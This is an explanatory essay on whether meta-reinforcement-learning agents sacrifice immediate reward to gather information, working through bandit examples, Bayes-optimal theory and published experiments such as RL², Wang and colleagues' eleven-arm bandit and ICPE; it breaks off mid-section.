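# Trained agents that give up immediate reward to gather information: the evidence from meta-reinforcement learning

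## Training agents to learn, and what it means to pay for information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. An episode is one run of these steps from a starting state to an end. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the expected total reward. Many designs discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

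A bandit is about the simplest problem of this kind. The agent has a limited number of pulls to divide among a few options, called "arms" after slot machines, which give rewards at rates it does not know. Each pull can earn a reward and also gives the agent information about that arm. Trying other arms may reveal one better than the best so far, but it uses up pulls on arms the agent already has reason to think are poor.

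People have mostly written the rules for trading off immediate reward against information by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an agent instead learns such a rule by training on many related tasks. Some of the resulting agents start a new task with an action that earns less reward than they could have had but reveals something about the task, and they earn more afterwards. Whether the early loss is a payment for information depends on what else could produce the same behaviour.

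### Two loops

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes meta-RL as one learning process inside another. The outer loop draws a task from a distribution, lets the agent work on it, changes the agent slightly to do better on similar tasks, and repeats. The inner loop is how the agent adapts while working on a single task. The survey's running example is a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, so no fixed routine works in all of them, but a robot that has trained in many kitchens can learn to start in a new one by opening the cabinets.

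In the agents that matter most here, the inner loop runs entirely in memory. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network, which carries internal activations forward from one step to the next. At each step the network received its previous action and the resulting reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changed the connection weights slowly, across thousands of tasks. The experimenters then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks. It still improved within each one, because its activations kept changing as rewards came in. When they removed the reward input, it played the bandits at chance level. The learning rule implemented by the activations can differ a lot from the one that tuned the weights, and can have its own learning rate and way of exploring. This design is called RL².

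A task block is the series of steps an agent takes on one sampled task with its memory intact (also called a trial, a lifetime or, confusingly, an episode). It may contain a hundred pulls of one bandit or several attempts at one maze. Some other meta-RL methods adapt the weights by gradient steps within each task and generally need several episodes of data to do it well. A network that learns in its activations can change its behavior after a single observation, so it can use one action to gather information and the next to act on it.

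One choice in the outer loop matters for everything that follows, namely which rewards count. For a block of H episodes, numbered from zero, the training objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k)\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, the average runs over tasks, and G(τ_k) is the discounted reward of episode k. With K = 0 every reward counts from the first step on, which makes it a cumulative-reward objective. With K above zero the agent gets K free episodes and training counts only what it earns afterwards (a final-episode objective). An agent can give up plenty of reward in a free episode, but the loss never enters the sum that training maximises. For an early loss to be a real cost, the early rewards have to count.

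### When information is worth its price

An agent pays for information when it takes an informative action that has a lower expected immediate reward than the action that looks best now. The value of the information is the expected gain in later reward from knowing what the informative action reveals. An agent that aims to maximize total reward should take the informative action when this gain exceeds the expected immediate reward it gives up.

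Suppose there are two machines. Machine A always pays 5. Machine B either pays 10 on every pull (probability 0.3) or pays nothing on every pull (probability 0.7), and one pull is enough to tell which.

- Price of trying B first: 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.
- Value of the answer with n pulls left afterwards: 0.3 × (10 − 5) × n = 1.5n.

With one pull left after the test, the answer is worth 1.5 and the agent should stay with A. With two left, it is worth 3 and the agent should try B. The test gives up the same immediate reward in both cases, but the answer is worth more with every further pull on which the agent can use it. The number of these pulls is the horizon. Beck and colleagues likewise note that in meta-RL generally, more exploration is optimal when rewards count over a longer period. Discounting works like a shorter horizon. If the pulls never end, the answer is worth 1.5γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds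 the 2 given up by the test once γ passes about 0.57.

If the good version of B paid 4 instead of 10, a pull would still reveal which version the agent faces. But that information would have no value at any horizon, because the agent would choose machine A either way.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a certain reward of 21. It can also go to a nearby bush, which gives a reward of −5 for the trip. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten the bush is better. A caterpillar that sets off forgoes the 21 and loses another 5, so its first step leaves it 26 worse off than eating. If γ is high enough, the optimal caterpillar goes anyway, then stays if the bush is good and otherwise returns to the weed for good. If γ is low, the optimal caterpillar eats where it is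 and never learns whether the bush is better. Since either choice can be optimal, an agent's refusal to explore is not by itself evidence that training failed to teach it the value of information.

### Putting the belief into the state

The machines were easy because one pull settled the matter. Usually evidence arrives piecemeal, and the agent has to keep track of which task it is probably facing. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat meta-RL as a decision problem with one hidden part that never changes within a block, the identity w of the task. After t steps the belief about w is

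$$b_t(w) \propto p(w)\,p_0(x_0 \mid w)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P(r_i, x_{i+1} \mid x_i, a_i, w)$$

where x, a and r stand for states, actions and rewards. This is Bayes' rule. It starts from how common task w is, then multiplies by how probable w makes the starting state and every reward and new state that followed the agent's actions. Tasks under which the observations would have been surprising lose weight. Humplik and colleagues show that the current state and this belief are together all an agent needs in order to act optimally. The rest of the history can go.

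One can therefore treat the pair (state, belief) as the state of a larger problem, the Bayes-adaptive decision process. The reward for an action in this larger problem is the average reward under the current belief, and each action moves the agent to a new state and a new belief at once. Leaving discounting aside, the best expected total with n steps to go is

$$V_n(x,b) = \max_a \left[\bar{R}(x,b,a) + \mathbb{E}\,V_{n-1}(x',b')\right]$$

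The equation has no separate term for information. An informative action scores low on the first part but high on the second, because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can do better. In the machine game with three pulls, trying B first is worth 3 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, and staying with A is worth 15. The policy that solves the equation is called Bayes-optimal. It earns the most expected reward over the whole block, given the task distribution and the evidence so far. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest problems, because that requires planning through every belief the agent might come to hold.

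Lidayan and colleagues use the same framework to divide the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is the expected reward under the best policy from the agent's current position if the agent had learned nothing yet. The value of information is how much the agent's experience adds to that. Searching an empty stretch of maze increases the value of information because it leaves less of the maze to search. Watching a television that changes channels at random does not increase it if the pictures cannot help the agent earn more reward, however unpredictable they are.

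### Why training on reward should be enough

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that ordinary meta-RL training pushes agents towards the equation's solution without anyone having to solve it. Each round of training samples a task from the prior, resets the agent's memory and lets the agent act. The agent is never told which task it faces, so its actions can depend only on what has happened in the block so far.

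Among training blocks that share the same opening history, tasks that tend to produce that history are over-represented relative to their original proportions, by exactly the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. So what happens next in those blocks matches, on average, what a Bayesian who had seen the same history would expect. The network only has to fit these outcomes, because the sampling already weights the tasks as Bayesian updating would. Training that raises average reward across blocks therefore raises average reward under the correct belief for each history, and the policy that maximizes this reward is by definition Bayes-optimal.

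When training maximises average reward over the whole block, later rewards count as well as immediate ones. A policy that gives up 2 on the first pull to gather information, then uses it to gain 3 over the next two, has the higher total. Training therefore favours that policy even though the objective includes no bonus for novelty, surprise or knowledge.

For this to work, the network's memory has to hold whatever the belief depends on. For a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start, that means the counts of heads and tails. The best estimate of the probability that the next toss lands heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network of 20 memory cells to predict tosses of such coins. When they plotted its internal states, the pattern closely resembled the lattice of possible counts.

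The argument assumes an optimal agent, one that has reached the best possible score, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Whether training produces such an agent depends on the network's capacity, the optimiser and how much of the past an agent can safely forget in the given class of tasks. Informative actions may be especially hard to learn. As Beck and colleagues explain, a robot cook has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can turn them into a meal, and it cannot learn to cook until it has found them.

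Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough to solve exactly. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers also translated each agent's internal states into the other's and checked whether the outputs were still right. This worked well from the network to the Bayes-optimal agent but less reliably in the other direction, which they attributed to networks keeping information that an optimal agent discards, such as the order of three coin tosses. The results are good evidence for small tasks, but Mikulik and colleagues leave open what kind of suboptimal behaviour appears when training does not converge.

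The theory also limits how much an agent should explore. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. They respond only to the expected return, and in new situations they act as if they knew how uncertain things were. People, by contrast, tend to avoid ambiguous options. An agent that gives up more immediate reward to reduce uncertainty than later reward justifies departs from the Bayes-optimal policy, as does one that explores too little.

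Many reinforcement learning systems add a bonus for exploring, such as a reward for observations the agent failed to predict. This bonus can change what the agent ends up doing. In the "noisy TV" problem, a standard cautionary example, an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a screen of random images and stays there.

Lidayan and colleagues demonstrated a related distortion in meta-RL, using two-armed bandits with reward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and a budget of ten pulls. With no bonus, the agents sampled too widely early in training and gradually stopped doing so. When the experimenters added a reward for each pull of whichever arm had produced the first win, the trained agents kept pulling that arm even when it was the bad one, and they never reached the best score. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if it has the form γφ(h_t)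 − φ(h_{t−1}), the change in some score φ of the history h, because such bonuses cancel out over the block. Using the same pull count as φ sped up training and did no harm. The form of any bonus used in training therefore affects how an agent's early losses should be interpreted.

### Hand-written rules, directed and random exploration

Researchers usually compare trained bandit players with algorithms that people designed. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, larger the less often the agent has pulled that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest sum. Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling) draws a task at random according to the tasks' current probabilities and acts as if that task were the true one. An arm's Gittins index is the fixed payment per pull that would make an agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the arm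 with the option of switching to the payment later. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal when the arms are independent and rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.9, machine B has an index of about 8.1, although its expected payoff on the next pull is only 3, because the agent may learn that B is good and keep playing it.

Thompson sampling explores, but it never compares the immediate reward an action gives up with the value of the information it provides. It always plays the action that would be best in some task that could still be the true one. So it never picks an action that is useful only for what it reveals, such as an arm that gives low reward in every task but shows which other arm is best.

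Directed exploration means choosing an option because it is more informative, as UCB does through its bonus. Random exploration means trying options through noise in choice, without regard to how informative each one is. A common version picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βq), where q is the action's estimated value and β controls how closely choices follow the estimates. Near β = 0 the choice is almost uniform. (Thompson sampling fits neither description well, since its choices are random but the randomness fades as the belief narrows.)

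Random exploration also gives up reward and turns up information, and the outer loop starts with it. Ortega and colleagues' recipe starts from β = 0 and raises it over training. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues at first rewarded the network for varied choices, then phased that reward out. An agent whose training stopped too soon could still make some choices at random.

### What an early loss could mean

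Interest in these agents goes beyond bandits. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, among other tendencies, unless someone explicitly counteracts this. The more general thesis of instrumental convergence is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so one can expect them even in agents whose final goals are unknown. Acquiring information is among the usual candidates, with exceptions that match the arithmetic above. Information that could never change a decision is worthless, and some information requires giving up more reward than it brings in. Some critics of the thesis argue that an agent with randomly selected desires is no more likely than not to pursue the supposedly convergent aims. Defenders answer that the models behind this criticism leave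 out actions that put an agent in a better position later.

Meta-RL experiments include actions that give up immediate reward to gather information, and the designer often rewards the agent only for doing the task. If the trained agent still takes these actions, then training on reward was enough to produce the tendency in that setting. This result is narrower than the thesis, because experimenters build these tasks so that information is useful. The agent's behaviour there doesn't show what share of all possible goals would favour the same behaviour.

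An early loss is not enough to establish even the narrower result. Suppose a trained agent opens the three-pull game with machine B. It may be seeking information because that information raises its reward on the next two pulls. It may seek information for its own sake, as a prediction-error bonus can train it to do, in which case it would also give up reward for information it cannot use. It may open with B out of fixed habit, because that always worked in training. Or it may have chosen B through leftover noise or an indirect route, and learned something that played no part in why training left the behaviour in place.

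Habit is the hardest of these to rule out. Training produced the habit because the information was valuable, so the habit does serve the goal there. Ortega and colleagues' argument does not rule it out, because the argument concerns behaviour on the histories that training covers, and behaviour on other histories depends on how the network generalises. If every training block had exactly three pulls, an agent that compares 1.5n with 2 and an agent that always opens with B would earn the same reward on every pull. They would behave differently only if someone changed the number of pulls, the reward given up for the information, or how useful the information is.

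## A bandit with one arm that reveals the best arm

One of the first meta-RL experiments was very similar to the machine game. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on bandits with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms was the target and gave a reward of 5 on every pull, while the other nine gave 1. The target's position changed at random between blocks of five pulls. Arm 11 gave a reward of one tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was the target.

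Arm 11 therefore never paid more than any other arm, but one pull was enough to identify the target. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with two arms whose payoffs were linked, the agent could learn about both arms while always choosing the one that looked better. In this task, the fastest way to find the target was to pull arm 11, which was sure to pay badly.

The agent was an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps) with 48 hidden units. Its inputs were its last choice, its last payoff and the number of the current step. The payoff was in one-hot form, with a separate input for each possible value, which made the code easier to learn. The agent was trained with advantage actor-critic, in which the network outputs choice probabilities and an estimate of the reward still to come, and training makes a choice more likely when it turns out better than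 the estimate. The training objective included all five payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.8 per pull, and the usual bonus for varied choices (the entropy bonus) faded out during training.

The trained agent pulled arm 11 once and then pulled the target four times.

### What the first pull costs and what it buys

Before the first pull, the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for an ordinary arm and 0.55 for arm 11. An agent that pulls arm 11 first therefore gives up 0.85 in expected immediate reward to learn which arm is best.

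The obvious alternative is to try the ordinary arms one by one and stay with the target once it turns up. An agent that does this has found the target by pull t with probability t/10, so it expects to earn 1 + 0.4t on that pull and 11.0 over five pulls. Pulling arm 11 first earns an expected 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55.

| Pulls in the block | Arm 11 first | Search | Payoff of arm 11 at which the two tie |
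|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.4 | −4.6 |
| 4 | 15.55 | 8.0 | −7.0 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.0 | −9.0 |

Pulling arm 11 first is a mistake if the agent has only one pull, but clearly right if it has two. With five pulls, the reward from arm 11 could fall to −9 before searching the other arms did as well. The agent would then be giving up 10.4 in immediate reward, about twelve times what it actually had to give up. The discount used in training narrows the margin somewhat (12.36 for pulling arm 11 first against 6.81 for searching, with a tie at −5), but it remains wide. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary reward training can produce an informative action that sacrifices immediate reward when the sacrifice is small. It provides little evidence about whether the agent would have given up anything close to what the information was worth.

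The small immediate loss from pulling arm 11 probably also made the behaviour easier to learn. Until the network can use arm 11's reward to identify the target, arm 11 is the worst arm. If a network pulls arm 11, hits the target on the next pull with probability p, and then stays with whatever arm it picked, it earns 4.55 + 16p in total. A network that picks an ordinary arm at random and stays there earns 7. Pulling arm 11 first is therefore better once p passes about 0.15, which is barely better than a blind guess. If arm 11 had given a reward of −5, p would have had to reach 0.5. The bonus for varied choices keeps the network trying arm 11 early in training, while it is still learning what the rewards mean. In later experiments with steeper early losses, similarly trained agents did not give up early reward for information.

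### Why standard bandit algorithms search instead

Wang and colleagues compared their agent with Thompson sampling and UCB. They gave Thompson sampling the true distribution of tasks, including what arm 11's payoffs mean, but it still tried the other arms one at a time. It never pulled arm 11 because it only pulls arms that could be the best, and arm 11 is not the best arm in any task. Each miss rules out one arm, which makes Thompson sampling's expected total exactly the 11.0 in the table.

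UCB did worse because it starts by pulling every arm once, even after finding the target, and five pulls are too few to get through all eleven arms. Pulling five different ordinary arms earns only 7 on average. Pulling arm 11 would not help, because standard UCB estimates each arm's value only from that arm's own payoffs.

*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) had already described a similar failure. In its example, one of K ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the good action's index, so trying it once reveals which action is good. Thompson sampling and UCB never choose this extra action, and their expected losses grow in proportion to K. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) uses the same example to show the limits of Thompson sampling, which works well when testing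 the most promising actions is also the best way to learn.

In this example, though, choosing the revealing action usually means giving up no immediate reward. Its average payoff is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)/(2K), which is higher than an ordinary action's whenever there are at least four ordinary actions (K ≥ 4). With ten, it averages about 0.146, against 0.1 for an ordinary action, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would choose it. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) changes the payoff to 1/2^θ, which makes the revealing action the worst one on average, but only by about 0.0001 when K is ten. The loss of immediate reward is therefore not what keeps Thompson sampling from choosing the revealing action. In Wang and colleagues' bandit the loss is substantial, at 0.85, so their task tests whether an agent will give up immediate reward for information, which the earlier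 example does not.

Russo and Van Roy proposed a rule called information-directed sampling (IDS). It picks the action, or random mixture of actions, with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained about which action is best. Regret is the shortfall from the best action's payoff. In the eleven-arm bandit, arm 11 falls 4.45 short of the target and yields log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, for a ratio of about 6. An ordinary arm falls 3.6 short on average and yields 0.47 bits, for a ratio of about 28. IDS would therefore start with arm 11, as the trained agent did. But IDS was designed for long horizons, and its ratio doesn't depend on the number of pulls left, so it would also pull arm 11 in a block of one pull, when the information is worthless.

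The knowledge gradient, an older rule, accounts for the number of pulls left. To score an arm, it estimates how much one observation would raise the expected payoff of the best-looking arm, multiplies this by the number of pulls left afterwards, and adds the expected payoff of the pull itself. With five pulls, arm 11 scores 0.55 + 4 × 3.6 = 14.95 and an ordinary arm scores 3.0. With one pull, the scores are 0.55 and 1.4, so the rule correctly favors arm 11 in the first case and an ordinary arm in the second. It fails when several observations are needed to change which arm looks best. Suppose a safe arm wins half the time, and a second arm has at most a one-in-four chance of being a good arm that wins three quarters of the time; otherwise it wins one quarter of the time. A single win cannot make the second arm look better than the safe one, so the knowledge gradient gives no value to the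 information from trying it, however many pulls remain.

### What else would pull arm 11 first

The main weakness of the experiment is that the informative arm was in the same position in every block, so the rule "always start with arm 11" fully describes the trained agent's first pull.

Position is only part of the problem. At the start of every block, the network's memory is in the same state, the step counter has the same value and no payoff has arrived. A fixed network must then draw its first choice from the same probabilities every time. A Bayes-optimal agent would also make the same first choice every time, because it would be solving the same problem. The first pull therefore cannot show whether the agent is following a habit or weighing the reward it gives up against the value of the information.

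The second pull is better evidence because the network has to respond to ten different payoffs with ten different arms, which shows that the information guides its choice. A table with ten entries would be enough to do this. Training on reward produced both steps, gathering useful information and then using it. It is still unclear whether the agent would stop pulling the informative arm if the information were no longer worth the reward it gives up.

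An agent that valued information for its own sake would also behave this way in the eleven-arm bandit. One pull of arm 11 leaves nothing more to learn, so the agent would then settle on the target, provided it also wanted reward. In other problems, valuing information this way can reduce reward. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can show a customer any selection of products. The customer picks a favourite from the selection, and the shop earns 1 for the customer's first choice overall, 1/2 for the second, and so on. Showing everything is always best and requires no learning. With enough products, however, a shop following a rule that adds a bonus for information about the customer's tastes will show everything once, then hide the favourite to find out the second choice, then hide that as well. Wang and colleagues' training included no bonus for information, which makes curiosity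 a less likely explanation than habit, but the behaviour alone cannot rule it out.

Wang and colleagues never varied the informative arm's position, the immediate reward the agent gave up by pulling it, or the horizon. They also never told the agent in advance which arm was best. Each of these four variations would have helped.

A test that varies arm 11's payoff or the number of pulls left would need to do so during training and show the agent the current value. If the experimenters had simply lowered the payoff after training, the agent could not have known before pulling the arm. Nor could it have recognised a one-pull block, because its step counter counted up from the start and every training block had five pulls. With the proper training, an agent that weighs the reward it gives up against the value of the information should leave arm 11 alone when only one pull remains, or when the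 arm's payoff falls below about −5 (given the discount of 0.8). Training a separate network at each payoff would be easier but would show less, because each network could still have its own fixed habit.

If the informative arm were moved around, it would need a visible mark, because otherwise the agent could find it only by chance. An agent that followed the mark would be choosing the arm by its role rather than its number, although always starting with the marked arm is also a habit.

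Giving the agent the answer in advance seems to me the most direct of the four tests. An agent that gathers information only to increase its reward should go straight to the target and earn 25, while a habitual agent would pull arm 11 anyway and earn 20.55. The experimenters might have managed this without retraining, by setting the last-choice and last-payoff inputs as if the agent had just pulled arm 11 and received its payoff. A success would have been informative, but a failure would have been hard to interpret because the network had never received such inputs at the first step.

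### Later bandits with a revealing action

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, used a purer version of the task, in which exactly one of N arms gives a reward and an extra arm gives none but shows which one does. Picking the extra arm gives up only the 1/N chance that a blind guess would have won. They compared three agents that shared a network design and learning rule and differed only in how they chose actions. Thompson sampling never picked the extra arm. Neither did a version of information-directed sampling that sought information about the arms' values, because it measured information by how uncertain an arm's value was, and the extra arm's value was certain to be zero. A version that also tried to predict the revealing observation did pick the extra arm.

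These agents each learned a single bandit from scratch, with no training across tasks, and their designers wrote a preference for information into the rule for choosing arms. The comparison therefore shows which kinds of information a designer has to include in that rule, but not whether training on reward can produce the same behaviour.

In a follow-up, Lu and colleagues built a chain of states in which the agent can either leave and collect that exit's reward or move on. One exit gives a reward of 1, and the end of the chain reveals which. With the successful version of IDS, the agent walked to the end and learned the best exit in roughly the same number of episodes however long the chain was. Lu and colleagues then changed the task so that the final state could never be rewarding. The agent now walked to the state just before the end and always left there. Leaving was certain to be the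 best choice for that episode, so its expected regret was zero. That made its ratio of regret to information zero as well, and no other action could have a lower ratio, however much information it provided. Adding a small constant to the regret term fixed the problem. Without that constant, the agent gives up reward for information only while it is unsure which action is best in its current state.

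Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, meta-trained a transformer agent, ICPE, to identify the best arm and then stop. (This is Alessio Russo, not the Daniel Russo of the revealing action.) In the main test, ICPE chose among five arms. Arm 1, the "magic" arm, was never the best, but its average payoff encoded which of the others was. The researchers increased the magic arm's noise from zero to a standard deviation of 1 while reducing the noise of the other arms. ICPE used the magic arm less as it became noisier, and still reached its target accuracy of about 90%.

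Another test comes closer to showing whether behaviour follows the value of the information, which Wang and colleagues' experiment could not do. It used ten arms and a chain of clues, in which each magic arm pointed to the next and the last one pointed to the best arm. With one or two magic arms, ICPE followed the chain from the start and stopped without ever pulling the best arm. With longer chains, it tried arms at random until it hit a magic one and followed the clues from there, which takes fewer pulls on average than working through the whole chain. But Russo and colleagues trained separate models for each chain length, so the result shows that training fits the strategy to the task, not that a single agent changes its strategy as the chain gets longer.

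ICPE also gave up nothing under its training objective by choosing the magic arm. Training applied the same small penalty to every pull and rewarded a confident, correct answer, while the arms' payoffs served only as observations. In a separate test that did count payoffs, ICPE explored until it was confident and then kept pulling the arm it had identified. It lost less reward overall than UCB, Thompson sampling and standard IDS, which started from Gaussian priors rather than knowledge of the code. The magic arm's average payoff was at most 1, against an average of 3 for the other arms, so each early pull of it gave up at least 2 on average. But ICPE's training had not taught it to count that loss, so it would have had the same reason to pull the magic arm if the loss had been a hundred times larger.

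## Ordinary bandits and the comparison with Bayes-optimal play

Most bandits have no arm like arm 11. Any arm may be the best one, and every pull earns something and reveals a little about the arm. In such a task, an agent sacrifices immediate reward for information only when it picks an arm that currently looks worse than another, and each such choice often gives up only about a tenth of a reward. A loss that small is hard to see in any single pull, so researchers have mostly compared the total reward of trained agents with that of a player known to be optimal or nearly so.

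### How much a try is worth

Suppose one arm gives a known reward k on every pull. Another arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and otherwise gives nothing. The agent should try the unknown arm if k is below a cut-off that depends on how many pulls are left.

With one pull left, information has no use. The unknown arm gives an average reward of 0.5, so the agent should try it only if k is below 0.5.

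With two pulls left, the agent can use the result of the first pull to choose the second. The estimate for the unknown arm (wins plus one, divided by pulls plus two) rises to 2/3 after a win and falls to 1/3 after a loss. For any k between 1/2 and 2/3, the agent should therefore stay after a win and move to the known arm after a loss. Trying the unknown arm first is worth

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\,k = \frac{5}{6} + \frac{k}{2}$$

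in total, and pulling the known arm twice is worth 2k. The two are equal at k = 5/9, or about 0.556. At this cut-off the agent gives up 1/18 on the first pull (5/9 − 1/2). Half the time it wins, and it then expects 1/9 more than k on the second pull, so the information is worth exactly the 1/18 it cost.

The same calculation gives a cut-off of 13/22, about 0.591, with three pulls left and about 0.616 with four. The most immediate reward an agent should expect to give up on its first try of the unknown arm is therefore zero with one pull left, 0.056 with two, 0.091 with three and 0.116 with four. The increases get smaller, but for any k below 1, a long enough horizon makes a try worthwhile. At k = 0.57, an agent that weighs the immediate reward it gives up against the value of the information should turn down the unknown arm with two pulls left and take it with three, even though the arms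 are the same.

When both arms are unknown, the agent can learn a lot without giving up immediate reward. The arms look the same at first, so it gives up nothing by pulling either one. If that pull loses, the other arm looks better, so switching gives up nothing either. But after two wins and one loss on the first arm, for example, the estimates are 3/5 and 1/2, so trying the second arm gives up 0.1 in expected immediate reward. A greedy player, which always takes the arm with the highest estimate, never gives up immediate reward in this way but may still sample several arms. Giving up immediate reward for information can therefore improve on the greedy score by at most the gap between that score and the best possible score.

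### Scores by number of arms and pulls

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) named its design RL² because it treated learning a reinforcement learning algorithm as itself a reinforcement learning problem. The recurrent network received the last action, the last reward and a signal marking the end of each episode. Training maximised discounted reward over the whole block of episodes on a task, so early losses reduced the total being maximised.

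For the bandits, they drew each arm's win probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and tested every combination of 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. They averaged the total reward over 1,000 new bandits and tuned the comparison algorithms separately for each combination.

| Pulls | Arms | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
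| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The ten-pull scores provide almost no evidence about whether RL² gives up reward for information, because greedy play is never more than 0.3 behind it. RL² earns about 4 to 7 more than greedy play with 100 pulls, and 21 to 38 more with 500. Duan and colleagues also ran a greedy player that sometimes picked an arm at random, at the best rate they could find. With 500 pulls, RL² gained at least twice as much over plain greedy play as this player did, so random exploration alone would not account for its gain.

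Too much exploration also reduces reward. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned far less than greedy play because it keeps trying new arms even when few pulls remain to use what it learns.

RL² fell well short of the Gittins player in the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins player's choices, and it then scored as well as the Gittins player. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward. When a trained agent doesn't explore enough, then, the fault may lie in the training algorithm even if the network and the objective are adequate.

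Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions. RL² beat every other method when a block had 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best) and lost to several when it had 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for the best). They suggest that ten episodes are too few to learn such an environment properly, so it is better to start exploiting early, and that training gets harder as blocks get longer. But they optimised the network for each block length, so these results show that training fits a strategy to a horizon, not that one agent changes its choices as its own horizon shrinks.

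Wang and colleagues studied the simplest case, two independent arms with uniformly drawn win probabilities and 100 pulls. After 20,000 training blocks, their agent lost less reward than Thompson sampling or UCB, but more than the Gittins player. They had tried 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount, picked the five that did best on 150 test blocks and reported their average on another 150. The result shows that this training can produce an agent that good, but a typical run would probably do worse.

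### How good a benchmark the Gittins index is

Wang and colleagues describe Gittins play as Bayes-optimal for a finite number of pulls. Strictly, the guarantee requires that the pulls never end and that rewards are discounted. *Reinforcement Learning*, an older survey of the field, notes the second condition. The index does not fall as the pulls run out. With a discount factor of 0.95, an untried arm of the kind above has an index of about 0.76, so a Gittins player would choose it over a known payoff of 0.7 even on the last pull, giving up 0.2 in expected reward for information it can never use.

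A trained agent can therefore beat the Gittins player in a short block by exploiting sooner, as *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out for the same bandit settings. This probably explains why RL² does slightly better in some of the shorter blocks. But no agent can beat a Bayes-optimal player on average. So when Wang and colleagues' agent loses to the Gittins player, that proves it was not optimal, though even a tie would not have proved it optimal.

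### Linked arms, where information is free

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on bandits in which the two win probabilities always added up to 1. A win on one arm is then the same evidence as a loss on the other, so both arms are equally informative. Greedy play is therefore Bayes-optimal, and the agent never has a reason to give up immediate reward for information. The probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy version, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium version, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard version. A fourth version drew one of the probabilities uniformly.

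On linked arms, agents trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins player and better than agents trained on independent arms. But training on linked arms hurt performance on independent ones. This would be expected if the network had learned to treat each win on one arm as evidence that the other was worse, which would leave little to gain from testing the other arm.

Agents trained on the easy or medium version also did well on bandits whose linked probabilities could take any values, and they did about as well on the hard version as agents trained on it. Agents trained only on the hard version transferred poorly. How much a trained agent explores thus depends heavily on the bandits it trained on, and that amount can be badly wrong for a new kind of bandit even though the agent observes every reward.

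### Comparing memory with an exact belief

Mikulik and colleagues compared the memory of the trained network with that of the optimal player, as well as their scores. Their four bandit tasks had two arms and 20 pulls. Two tasks gave rewards of 0 or 1, with win probabilities drawn either uniformly for both arms or from distributions that favoured one arm. The other two gave normally distributed rewards, and the arms' mean rewards varied a lot in one task and little in the other. The discount factor was 0.95, and training ran for 100 million steps, compared with two million pulls in Wang and colleagues' independent bandits.

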